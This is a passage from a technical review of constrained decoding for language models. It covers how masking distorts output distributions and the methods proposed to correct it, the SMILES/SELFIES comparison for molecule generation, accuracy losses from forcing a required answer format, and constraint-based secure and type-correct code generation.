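Ordinary masking in effect treats h, the probability of finishing validly after a given token, as equal for all admissible tokens. Alpay and Senturk prove that a masked step is exact if and only if h is equal for all of them. They also prove that if the largest h among the admissible tokens is Γ times the smallest, the KL divergence of the masked step from the exact one is at most log Γ. In their example, a model gives one token probability 0.6 and another 0.4, and it finishes validly 10% of the time after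 the first and 1% of the time after the second. Masking leaves the second token at 0.4, while the exact correction lowers it to 0.0625. The divergence at this step is about 0.47 nats, and the bound is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

Computing h exactly is usually infeasible, partly because a neural language model's probabilities depend on the whole text so far. Two continuations that differ in one early token therefore share no later calculations. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, point out that even requiring a sentence to end in "dog" means summing over every sentence that does. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^51 ways to write the next ten.

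The grammar can also make the exact calculation hard. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that for general context-free grammars the calculation is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. This holds even if the model ignores context and gives every symbol the same probability. In that case h is the share of continuations that are valid, so computing it would also give the number of strings of a given length that the grammar allows, and that counting problem is known to be #P-complete.

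For some small sets of outputs, the calculation is feasible, so researchers can measure the distortion. Nie and colleagues used the 988 strings of balanced brackets that are at most 16 characters long and three levels deep. They measured total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, the distance between the masked model and the constrained target was 0.996. On JSON formats with between 3 and 24 valid outputs, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

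The distance of 0.996 reflects the target as much as the mask. Without a mask, Qwen3-8B would write a valid bracket string about once in ten million attempts, and the constrained target is the distribution of those rare successes. Each further bracket is another chance to break the rule, so the successes tend to be short. In a separate test with a simple artificial model, the strings averaged 2.77 characters under the constrained target and 5.85 under the mask. Someone who wanted a varied set of bracket strings might well prefer the masked ones. The constrained target is the valid distribution closest to the original model, but staying close is not obviously desirable when the original model is very bad at the task.

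Common methods for speeding up generation don't remove the distortion. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The check reproduces the large model's distribution exactly, including any changes a mask has made to it. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in 33 combinations of models and rules.

### Estimating the chance of a valid ending

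Since h can't be computed exactly in practice, the repairs estimate it or correct for it indirectly. The most direct way to estimate it is to let the model continue several times from every candidate token and count the valid endings. With eight trial continuations per candidate, Nie and colleagues reduced the distance for the artificial model from 0.418 to 0.018, but this took about 86 extra runs of the model for every position in the output. An alternative that needs almost no extra computation looks one step ahead and adds up the probability of the tokens that would be admissible after each candidate, reusing the probabilities of the current step. It reduced the distance only to 0.359, and on three small JSON formats it slightly increased the distance, for example from 0.575 to 0.622.

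*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes an estimate of h that improves with use. The method, ASAp, starts by assuming that h is 1 everywhere, which is the same as ordinary masking. Whenever the mask removes probability, ASAp records how much and lowers its estimate of h for the text so far and for every shorter text that led to it. It then uses the lowered estimates when generating later outputs.

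In the five-bit example, a first output of 00000 is enough to correct the second. The feasible mass is 1/2 at each of the four steps after the initial 0, so the estimate of h after that 0 falls to 1/16, and the second output starts with 0 with the correct probability of 1/17. The first output, however, came from the uncorrected distribution. If it had started with 1, the estimate for 0 would not have changed, and the second output would have come from the same uncorrected distribution.

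Such a memory helps someone who draws thousands of outputs for one prompt more than someone who needs a single answer. It also builds up slowly in realistic grammars. Özgü and colleagues limited ASAp to 100 outputs per grammar, because it uses more computing resources with every output, and found it further from the constrained target than plain masking on 11 of 14 grammars. Li and colleagues, the developers of AdapTrack, drew 2,000 outputs per problem, and even then ASAp was slightly worse than masking on two of three realistic sets of problems and level with it on the third. Both comparisons come from developers of rival methods, and the first stops ASAp early, but both indicate that ASAp's estimates take many outputs to become useful.

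### Going back on an earlier choice

AdapTrack keeps the same kind of record but uses it on the output in progress. When its estimates fall, it rechecks the tokens already written. It keeps each token with a chance equal to the token's probability under the new estimates divided by its probability under the old ones. Otherwise it draws a different token at that position and continues from there.

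In the PyTorch example, the model writes `matrix` with probability 60.46%. Once the mask removes `rank`, the corrected probability of `matrix` is 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps `matrix` with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and tries another beginning, most likely the one that leads to `linalg.matrix_rank`. Sampling `matrix` and then keeping it at this rate gives it exactly its corrected probability.

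In the five-bit example, the mask blocks a 1 at each of the four steps after an initial 0. Each block lowers the corrected probability of that initial 0, from 1/2 to 1/3, then to 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17, and the method may go back each time. A single run therefore produces 00000 with the right probability.

That exactness depends on every continuation after an initial 1 being valid in this example. AdapTrack assumes that an unexplored branch has no dead ends. Li and colleagues' proof covers the odds among outputs that the search has already explored, so the method can still favour a branch whose dead ends it has not yet found.

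AdapTrack's largest gains came on a test designed to provoke the failure. The test covers 419 functions in TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, whose names are longer in version 2 than in version 1. With version 2 installed, a code model with seven billion parameters gave the right name 7% of the time without a mask, 18% with one and 55% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 files of real code that call such functions, the figures were 22%, 36% and 49%. The gains on general programming problems were smaller, at most about five percentage points for a model's top answer.

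On average, AdapTrack ran the model 20% more often than masking did with version 1 and 60% more often with version 2, where there was more to correct. This is a modest amount of extra computation compared with drawing whole outputs again, but these outputs were short function names, and AdapTrack could have to go back many more times in a long document. Going back at most eight tokens preserved nearly all of the benefit.

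### Running several outputs in parallel

Sequential Monte Carlo takes a different approach and corrects the distortion across a group of outputs instead of within one. Loula and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, and Dang and colleagues describe the procedure when it uses a mask. The program keeps k partial outputs, called particles, and repeats three operations:

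1. It extends each particle by one token, drawn from the masked model.
2. It gives each particle a weight equal to the feasible mass at that step. A particle for which the mask removed 90% of the probability has a weight of 0.1.
3. It draws k new particles from the old ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Particles with low weights tend to vanish, and copies of the others take their places.

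Each weight multiplies by the feasible mass that the mask divided by, which undoes the division in the distortion formula. With a very large number of particles in the five-bit example, half start with 0. These have a weight of 1/2 at the next step, while the others have a weight of 1. After the first resampling, a third of the particles start with 0, and later resamplings reduce this to a fifth, a ninth and a seventeenth. AdapTrack gives the same fractions, because both methods correct for the dead end one feasible mass at a time.

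With one particle there is no correction, and with only a few it can come too late. Suppose each particle has a one-in-five chance of choosing a first token that leads to the best answer, and the problems with the other tokens appear only later. Four independent particles will all miss the best answer 41% of the time, and resampling can't recover it because it only copies beginnings that at least one particle has chosen. With sixteen particles the chance of missing it falls to 3%, but the program has to run the model for all sixteen at every step.

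Dang and colleagues tested this on Spider, a benchmark in which models translate database questions into SQL. With a mask, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answered 59.8% of 500 questions correctly using one particle, 65.4% using four and 67.2% using eight. This suggests that moving towards the constrained target can improve the answers as well as the probabilities.

Lipkin and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation needed for the first operation in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. Their method draws a token, checks only that token rather than the whole vocabulary, and draws again if it is inadmissible. It uses these attempts to estimate the feasible mass needed for the weights. This matters when each check is slow, for example because it runs a program.

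### Looking ahead with a simpler model

Fewer particles are enough if the program can estimate h before it chooses a token. Dang and colleagues do this with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of language model. It has a fixed number of hidden states, and the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state. Many different texts can lead to the same state and so have the same probabilities for what follows, unlike in neural models. This lets the program compute the chance of a valid ending.

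Their token-budget mask uses a backward record that shows only whether a valid ending still fits. Their method, P-GCD, extends this record to store the total probability of the valid endings for every combination of an automaton transition and a hidden state. During generation, P-GCD multiplies the neural model's probabilities by those of the constrained hidden Markov model, each raised to a tunable exponent. Sequential Monte Carlo corrects for the hidden Markov model's errors.

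To train the hidden Markov model, Dang and colleagues drew two million samples from the neural model, which took about two hours on one graphics processor. Fitting it took another 0.2 to 3 hours. The main drawback is slower generation. With 1,024 hidden states, generation took 3.1 times as long as it did without constraints, and with 16,384 states it took 10.2 times as long, compared with 1.1 times for either kind of ordinary mask.

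The SQL results hardly justify this. With one particle, P-GCD answered 56.2% of the questions correctly, fewer than plain masking. It beat plain masking with four particles (67.9%) and with eight (69.1%). But the token-budget mask reached 69.0% with eight particles and no hidden Markov model, so almost all the improvement at that size came from making sure outputs finish. On 500 questions, a gap of two points could also be chance. P-GCD did somewhat better on 1,000 function calls in JSON. With sixteen particles, it got 71.5% right, while plain masking got 69.7%.

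Ahmed and colleagues approximate the model near one output at a time. The model first writes an ordinary draft, which may break the rule. They then compute how probable each alternative token would be at each position if the rest of the draft stayed the same. Treating the positions as independent lets them condition on the rule exactly and draw valid outputs close to the draft. They weight these outputs by their probability under the real model and resample. The approximation is accurate only near the draft, so the method works better for violations that a few changed words can fix than for those that require a different structure.

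### Reading the parser's state

The newest repair, which Özgü and colleagues published in August 2026, uses information the masking program already has. To compute a mask, the program tracks its place in the grammar (the parser state) and its place within a half-written word or symbol (the lexer state). Both give some indication of how likely the output is to end well. For example, a position inside six open brackets is riskier than one inside a single bracket.

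Their method, SHIM, learns the connection from examples:

- The model writes 1,000 outputs without a mask.
- For every token in them, the program records the parser state, the lexer state and the token itself, along with whether the finished output was valid.
- A small statistical model learns to predict validity from the other three. One version is a logistic regression and another is a neural network with two small layers.

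Fitting takes at most five minutes. During generation, the program multiplies each admissible token's probability by the predicted chance that it leads to a valid ending, then rescales. The mask still removes every inadmissible token, so a bad prediction can distort the output but can't make it invalid.

Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM with Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, on 14 grammars for logical formulas about binary numbers. Averaging their results over the grammars gives these figures:

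| Method | KL divergence from the constrained target | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking alone | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 outputs | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, logistic regression on the next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression was even faster than plain masking, probably because it avoided beginnings that force the model into long endings. It matched or beat masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. The SQL evidence covers only four queries, and on the one that combined two tables, plain masking was closer to the target, at 0.251 against 0.375. ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single output on the full SQL grammar, while SHIM needed three or four seconds.

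These divergences probably understate the distortion. Özgü and colleagues computed them only over valid outputs that appeared among 1,000 unmasked samples, and renormalized each method's probabilities over that set. A mask distorts the distribution most when it promotes outputs that the original model almost never produces. If such an output is missing from the 1,000 samples, the measure excludes it, however often the masked model produces it.

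SHIM also needs a model that already succeeds fairly often and a grammar that many requests share. Qwen3-8B succeeds on brackets once in ten million tries, so 1,000 samples would almost certainly contain no valid output to learn from. In the agent workloads described earlier, every request has its own set of tools, so there may be no time to draw 1,000 samples and fit a correction for each new grammar.

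### Molecules that cannot be invalid

All of these repairs try to imitate rejection sampling without spending compute on outputs that will be discarded. In chemistry, generating and discarding invalid outputs often takes little compute, and a 2024 study found that molecule generators worked better when they were able to produce them.

Chemists use language models to propose new molecules, written as text. The usual notation is SMILES, in which letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose branches, and matching digits mark the two atoms that bond to close a ring. Benzene, for example, is `c1ccccc1`. Some strings don't describe a possible molecule. `c1ccccc` opens a ring and never closes it, and `C(C)(C)(C)(C)C` gives one carbon atom five bonds when it can form only four.

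SELFIES is a newer notation that makes such errors impossible. Its decoder reads the symbols in order and tracks how many bonds each atom has left. If a symbol specifies more bonds than are available, the decoder reduces the number. For example, the string `[F][=C]` specifies a double bond between fluorine and carbon, but fluorine can form only one bond, so the decoder makes it a single bond. Every sequence of symbols therefore yields a valid molecule. The notation itself enforces this hard constraint, without a mask or a penalty.

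Skinnider (2024), in *Invalid SMILES Are Beneficial Rather Than Detrimental to Chemical Language Models*, compared models trained on SMILES with models trained on SELFIES. Every SELFIES output was valid, while the SMILES models produced some invalid strings, which he discarded. The remaining SMILES molecules resembled the training molecules more closely than the SELFIES molecules did. The SELFIES molecules had structural biases, and the SELFIES models were also worse at generating valid molecules outside the training set.

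His explanation is that invalid strings are mostly poor samples. The SMILES models gave them lower probabilities than valid strings, so discarding them removed many unlikely outputs. A SELFIES model also produces poor samples, but the decoder turns them into valid molecules, so a validity check can't filter them out.

The comparison alone could not establish this, because the two notations differ in many other ways that might affect learning. Skinnider therefore ran a causal test within SELFIES. He relaxed or removed the rules about how many bonds an atom can form, so that SELFIES strings could describe impossible molecules, and then discarded the invalid results. The remaining molecules matched the training data better than those generated with the rules in force. Since the notation was otherwise the same, this is good evidence that enforcing validity was partly responsible for the poorer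 match.

Discarding invalid SMILES is rejection sampling, as in the bit-string example, and preserves the model's learned odds among valid strings. When a SELFIES string specifies an impossible structure, the decoder instead produces a valid molecule, which gains that string's probability. For example, `[F][=C]` and `[F][C]` both decode to fluoromethane, so it receives the probability of both strings. A mask would distort the odds differently, by moving the probability of an inadmissible symbol to all the admissible symbols at that step, so the study does not test masking directly.

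Discarding invalid outputs is practical here because most SMILES strings from a well-trained model are valid. If nine in ten are, discarding the rest wastes little, so the repairs described above could not save much. Qwen3-8B gets the bracket strings right only once in ten million attempts, so discarding would require ten million outputs, on average, for each one kept. For cases in between, it can help to train the model to satisfy the rule more often before discarding its failures.

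## Reasoning tasks: the cost of a required answer format

Language models usually do better on problems with several steps if they write out their working before the answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. A required format can interfere with this by leaving no room for the working or by making the model write it in an unfamiliar form. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about how much this lowers accuracy and whether the drop comes from the mask or merely from asking for a format.

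### The 2024 dispute

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with two ways of getting JSON. One was a prompt asking for an object with a field for the reasoning and a field for the answer. The other was JSON mode, a setting in the software that serves the model, which is meant to ensure valid JSON. Their reasoning tasks included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of several names. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

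| Model and task | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

The order of the fields explains the worst figures, at least for GPT-3.5. On Last Letter, its JSON mode always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before doing any reasoning. A stricter schema could have fixed this. On classification tasks, the format often helped. Gemini's accuracy at choosing among 49 diagnoses rose from 41.6% in free text to 84.9% in JSON mode, probably because the format narrowed the possible answers.

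.txt, which develops the Outlines engine and so has a stake in the question, published a reply in November 2024. Its main objection is easy to check. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt pointed out that a JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter told Llama to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or describing the fields. He also showed how much the free-text score depended on how answers were extracted. On one set of recorded outputs, the score was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues used as a parser, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns.

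Kurt then ran Llama 3 8B with and without a mask, using matched prompts. The mask raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects, where the model tracks items through a series of swaps. These gains are small. Last Letter has only 150 test questions, so the difference there is six answers.

A month later, Castillo noticed in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* that Kurt's unmasked prompts for GSM8K and Last Letter also asked for JSON. On those two tasks, Kurt had measured the effect of the mask but not of requesting the format. Castillo gave the unmasked model plain-text prompts instead and still found no real loss for Llama. But GPT-4o mini scored 95.1% on Shuffled Objects in free text and 89.8% under a schema mask. With three worked examples in the prompt, the gap widened, with scores of 92.7% and 65.9%.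 JSON obtained through function calling, without the schema mask, scored 69.5% in this second test, so most of the loss occurred without the mask.

### Separating the request from the mask

Measuring the effects of the format request and the mask separately requires three conditions: free text, a prompt that asks for the format, and the same prompt with a mask. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open models this way on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, in four formats. Requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. They found a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of these it was already present without a mask.

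Reddy and colleagues found the opposite on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters scored 76.0% with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 47.6% when a mask enforced it. Across six models, asking for JSON lowered scores by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered them by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points. The schema had a list of steps before the answer, so the masked models could still work through the problem before answering.

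The choice of task explains some of the disagreement. For maths in JSON alone, Lee and colleagues' results average out to a loss of 6.6 points from requesting the format and another 4.3 from the mask. Scoring may explain more. Lee and colleagues found that rule-based scoring missed correct maths answers in unfamiliar markup, so they had a language model judge equivalence, which reduced the measured loss. The masked scores in Reddy and colleagues' comparison are identical to those they report elsewhere for answers that are both correct and valid, so masked outputs may have been scored more strictly than those in the other two conditions. But in a separate run of four of the models, only 2% to 9% of masked outputs were invalid, too few to account for gaps of more than 20 points. Both studies show that requesting a format lowers scores, but how much the mask adds to the loss is still uncertain.

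Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, reports a large drop in accuracy with masking, though the masking itself probably has little to do with it. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry satisfied the schema, both with a prompt alone and with a mask for that schema, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48.0% with the mask. In 102 of the 104 incorrect entries produced with the mask, the only error was the length of the meeting. For example, the model entered a 30-minute meeting as 180 minutes.

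A mask can change an output only where the model would otherwise have written a token the mask forbids. All 200 unmasked entries were valid, so a mask that enforced exactly the same schema would have had almost nothing to remove. Either the engine enforced something narrower, such as a fixed order of fields, or the two runs differed in some other way. Ray's broader tests, on three models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, are easier to interpret. A mask that allowed only a bare answer reduced accuracy on two-step arithmetic from 32.2% to 5.3%. But without the mask, only a third of the outputs were valid, and 3.3% were both correct and usable by a program.

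### How a forced format can change an answer

Masking one step produces a KL divergence of log(1/α) from the model's own distribution, where α is the feasible mass, because the mask multiplies the probability of every remaining token by 1/α. As Reddy and colleagues note, no other distribution over the admissible tokens is closer to the model's own, so any method that obeys the rule at that step moves the distribution at least this far.

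The feasible mass is often low at the start of a JSON answer, because a chat model is more likely to begin with a word such as "Ok". The mask forces an opening brace instead. The brace itself is harmless, but later probabilities depend on an opening that the model would rarely have written. This problem is separate from the changed odds among whole outputs in the bit-string examples, and it can arise even when only one token is admissible.

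Reddy and colleagues give the example of the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81 with a schema that has only an answer field. The masked model answered 27, to which it gave a probability of 0.46. That is 81 divided by 3, only the first step of the solution. When the model first wrote a solution in free text, it gave nearly all the probability to the correct answer, 14.

They also derive a limit on how much the mask can change the share of outputs that are both valid and correct. The limit is √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence over the whole output. If the mask removes probability at only one step, and the feasible mass there is 0.5 (0.69 nats), the share can change by at most 59 percentage points. Above 2 nats the limit exceeds 100 points and rules nothing out, and a single step with a feasible mass of 0.01 (4.6 nats) is enough for that. A large divergence therefore doesn't show whether the answers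 got worse. The mask may have forced the model into a wrong answer or only replaced "Ok" with a brace.

In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) identify a different problem, which would remain even if masking caused no distortion. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer in one step, with a fixed number of layers of computation. Earlier theoretical work shows that such a step can compute no more than a constant-depth threshold circuit, which has a fixed number of layers of simple counting gates. Complexity theorists widely believe that these circuits cannot decide whether a route exists between two points in an arbitrary network of one-way links. If the model can write intermediate steps first, each token can record part of the calculation, and a suitable model can in principle solve the route problem. The proof covers only formats with a finite number of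 possible answers.

The limit applies equally to an unmasked model that answers immediately. What matters is whether the grammar leaves room for the working.

### Free reasoning with a masked answer

CRANE, the method that Banerjee and colleagues propose, turns the mask on and off during a single output:

1. The prompt asks the model to reason in ordinary text and to put formulas between the markers `<<` and `>>`.
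2. The model writes without a mask until it produces `<<`.
3. The mask enforces the grammar until the model produces `>>`.
4. The model continues without a mask and may open another marked span later.

They tested nine models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems with variables in place of numbers, so that each answer is a formula. Five of the models show the pattern (accuracy in per cent):

| Model | Direct answer, no mask | Direct answer, mask | Free reasoning, no mask | CRANE | Tokens, masked direct answer | Tokens, CRANE |
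|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 | 25 | 131 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 | 27 | 159 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 | 36 | 170 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 | 17 | 269 |
| QwQ 32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 | 34 | 238 |

Adding a mask to a direct answer changed accuracy by between −1 and +5 points across the nine models. The masked answers scored lower than CRANE mainly because they included no reasoning. CRANE also beat unmasked reasoning by 2 to 10 points, partly because 5% to 18% of the formulas written after unmasked reasoning had syntax errors.

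CRANE used 5 to 16 times as many tokens as a masked direct answer, but at most 12% more than free reasoning. Nearly all of the extra tokens therefore come from reasoning, which a developer who wants accurate answers would probably use anyway.

CRANE gives up part of the guarantee because the mask starts only if the model writes the opening marker, and the instruction to write that marker is a soft constraint. Up to 12% of CRANE's outputs did not parse, compared with up to 9% of masked direct answers.

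A grammar can also allow reasoning. On FOLIO, where the model translates English statements into formal logic, the grammar allowed comments, and the models could reason in them. Masking from the first token then beat unmasked reasoning for all three models tested. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 39.4% with masking from the first token and 32.0% with unmasked reasoning. CRANE scored 46.3% and used fewer tokens than masking from the first token.

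### Drafting first and formatting second

CRANE leaves the answer embedded in the reasoning, which is no use when the output has to be an object from its first character, as in a tool call. Reddy and colleagues proposed draft-conditioned constrained decoding for this case in March 2026. It uses two passes:

1. The model answers the question in free text, with no mask.
2. A second pass receives the question and the draft and writes the final object under a mask. The same model can do this, or a smaller one.

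The second pass uses the same mask as before, but the draft makes the required format and the right answer more probable. For Llama 3.2 1B, the average feasible mass rose from 0.46 to 0.82. A program can also generate several drafts and keep the one that leads to the highest feasible mass, though a majority vote worked better in both models Reddy and colleagues tried. A high feasible mass means the draft fits the format easily, which can also be true of a wrong draft.

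The accuracies on MATH-500 (in per cent) were:

| Model | Free draft | Mask from the start | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

The draft helped every model, but the final answers were still 4 to 19 points less accurate than the drafts. In the four models that Reddy and colleagues examined more closely, between 16% and 27% of correct drafts led to a wrong final answer. Copying a finished answer into a field should be easy, so some of these may be scoring errors, such as a fraction marked wrong because it was written in a different notation. The second pass almost never corrected a wrong draft.

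The gain depends on a large token budget. With a limit of 600 tokens, split equally between the two passes, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 17.4%, against 14.0% with a mask from the start. Most of its 23-point gain in the table disappears when both methods get the same small budget. For Llama 3.1 8B, a draft of up to 256 tokens added 0.6 points, while one of up to 1,024 added 6.2.

The extra running time was modest. The 7-billion-parameter model took 1.78 minutes to complete the whole benchmark on one graphics processor, compared with 1.57 minutes with masking alone. The smallest two models took 36% and 46% longer. Without any mask, the 7-billion-parameter model finished in 0.15 minutes, and this gap between masked and unmasked runs is far larger than the engine tests on JSON would suggest.

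### Models trained to reason first

Reasoning models have learned in training to write long working before they answer, so they might not need a separate draft, but there is little direct evidence on this. Banerjee and colleagues included several reasoning models, including QwQ 32B, but capped their outputs at 600 tokens, which leaves such models little room for their usual working.

Reddy and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It scored 63.2% on MATH-500 in free text. When it drafted its reasoning freely and then wrote its answer under a mask, it scored 51.2%. When it wrote only the draft and an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size formatted the answer, the score was 62.6%.

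They conclude that masking just the final answer is enough to hurt accuracy. But the version with the second model also masks the final answer, and it lost only 0.6 points. More likely, the distilled model is bad at writing JSON and the ordinary one is better at it. If so, the 12-point loss comes from having the distilled model do the formatting.

Lee and colleagues report that open models recover most of the lost accuracy if they reason first or reformat the answer in a second pass. Some newer commercial models lost little accuracy to begin with. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, with no visible or hidden reasoning beforehand, scored between 2.0 points lower and 7.6 points higher with enforced JSON than in free text. These models are small and inexpensive, so the result does not require a large model. It may depend on familiarity with JSON, since GPT-5.4 nano's maths accuracy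 fell by 59 points when it had to write XML under a mask.

Free reasoning before a short JSON answer removes most of the loss, and the rest seems to depend on how well the model handles the format. Longer outputs are harder to protect because the model has to write all of the text in the required format. Lee and colleagues used no mask and asked for essays and other writing in LaTeX, a markup language for documents. Thinking first did not help GPT-5 nano, whose quality score fell by 7.9 points with thinking and 4.8 without. Writing the piece in plain text and converting it afterwards reduced the losses to 1.1 points with thinking and 1.5 without.

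## Program code: masking and fine-tuning on the same requirement

A program can follow its language's grammar and still compute the wrong result, contain a security hole or fail to compile. Researchers have therefore tried to extend masking beyond syntax, first to security rules and then to types, the kinds of value (such as number or text) that each part of a program handles. They have also fine-tuned models to meet the same requirements, so some of the most direct comparisons of the two approaches come from code.

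### Secure code in 2024

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches on CodeGen, a code model with 2.7 billion parameters. The fine-tuned version is SVEN (He and Vechev, 2023), which uses prefix tuning. This method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a short series of vectors placed before every prompt. The vectors have about 0.1% as many parameters as the model.

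The benchmark, CodeGuard+, has 91 prompts in C, C++ and Python that tend to provoke 34 known types of security flaw, such as reading past the end of an array. Each prompt comes with tests that check whether the generated code works correctly. Two analysis programs then check the code for flaws, and a warning from either one counts as a failure.

The main measure, secure-pass@1, is the chance that a single output is both correct and secure. SVEN's developers had used the share of distinct, compilable programs that were secure, whether or not they worked. On that measure, a completion that contained nothing but comments counted as a success. These are the results, in per cent:

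| Model | Correct | Correct and secure | Secure, older measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 61.4 | 33.8 | 54.1 |
| SVEN | 55.2 | 36.3 | 67.4 |
| CodeGen with constraints | 61.1 | 51.3 | 79.1 |
| SVEN with constraints | 54.2 | 46.3 | 79.4 |

Prefix tuning added 2.5 points to secure-pass@1, while constraints added 17.5. Using both was worse than using constraints alone. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because prefix tuning makes the model less often correct, and the table supports them. Without constraints, about 45% of CodeGen's correct programs were insecure, compared with 34% of SVEN's. With constraints, the figures were 16% and 15%, so the combination scored lower because it produced fewer correct programs.

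The comparison favoured the constraints, because the researchers wrote them for each prompt, knowing which flaw it was likely to provoke. For a prompt that reserves memory, they required the phrase `if (buf == NULL)`, which is the missing safety check itself. SVEN received no such prompt-specific guidance, and its training data covered only nine of the 34 types of flaw. It scored 51.1% on prompts for those nine and 27.9% on the rest. Constrained CodeGen scored 44.3% on the rest, which implies about 64% on the nine. Since it also did better on the flaws SVEN was trained on, the gap in SVEN's training data does not fully explain the difference.

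In CodeLlama 34B, the largest open model tested, the constraints raised secure-pass@1 from 49% to 61% but lowered the share of correct programs from 82% to 70%. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model writes insecure code.

### Security rules that fit into a phrase

Every rule had to either require or ban a phrase in the code. This works well when security depends on which function the programmer calls. For example, the constraints for one Python library require `yaml.safe_load` and ban `yaml.load`. Rules of this kind covered 42 of the 91 prompts. For arrays, the researchers used a template that checks whether an index is within bounds, and filled in the variable names from the prompt.

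Rules about order do not fit this form. Checking that a pointer is valid protects the program only if the check comes before the pointer is used, but a required phrase can appear in the wrong place. The rule against using memory after releasing it became a ban on the word `buffer`, which also blocks harmless uses. The phrases are therefore neither sound nor complete as tests of security. A decoder also cannot reject an unfinished program because it has not yet checked a user's input, since the check may come later.

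The decoder is related to grid beam search. It keeps 25 partial programs, blocks tokens that would lead to a banned phrase, and inserts required phrases into some of the candidates. Some outputs still lacked a required phrase, so the guarantee came partly from rejection sampling, in which the system generated up to 100 outputs per prompt to collect ten that complied.

Fu and colleagues also tried a soft penalty at decoding time, using MuCoLa, a method designed for ordinary text. MuCoLa starts with a draft of the whole output and repeatedly adjusts all its tokens at once to increase the output's probability under the model plus a weighted bonus for meeting each constraint. With the three-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model, MuCoLa lowered secure-pass@1 from 46.1% to 39.6%, while the beam method raised it to 59.6%. MuCoLa had trouble distinguishing `[` from `(`, an error that matters little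 in prose but usually breaks code.

### Checking types in an unfinished program

Type rules are more precise than security rules, and compilers already enforce them. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that in its tests, an average of 94% of the compile errors in model-written TypeScript were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. A context-free grammar cannot generally express type rules, because whether `total + 1` is valid depends on the type `total` was given earlier in the program.

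An ordinary compiler is no help during generation, because it would reject almost every unfinished program, even one with a well-typed continuation. Suppose a program has converted a text into a number called `num` and now reads `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` takes text, so most continuations are wrong:

| Next characters | Result |
|---|---|
| `;` | Syntax error, because the parenthesis is still open |
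| `ber` | Refers to `number`, which the program has not declared |
| `()` | Calls a number as if it were a function |
| `, 10)` | Gives `parseInt` a number instead of text |
| `.toString()` | Valid, because it turns the number into text |

A grammar rules out only the first. CodeLlama 34B, left to itself, chose the fourth.

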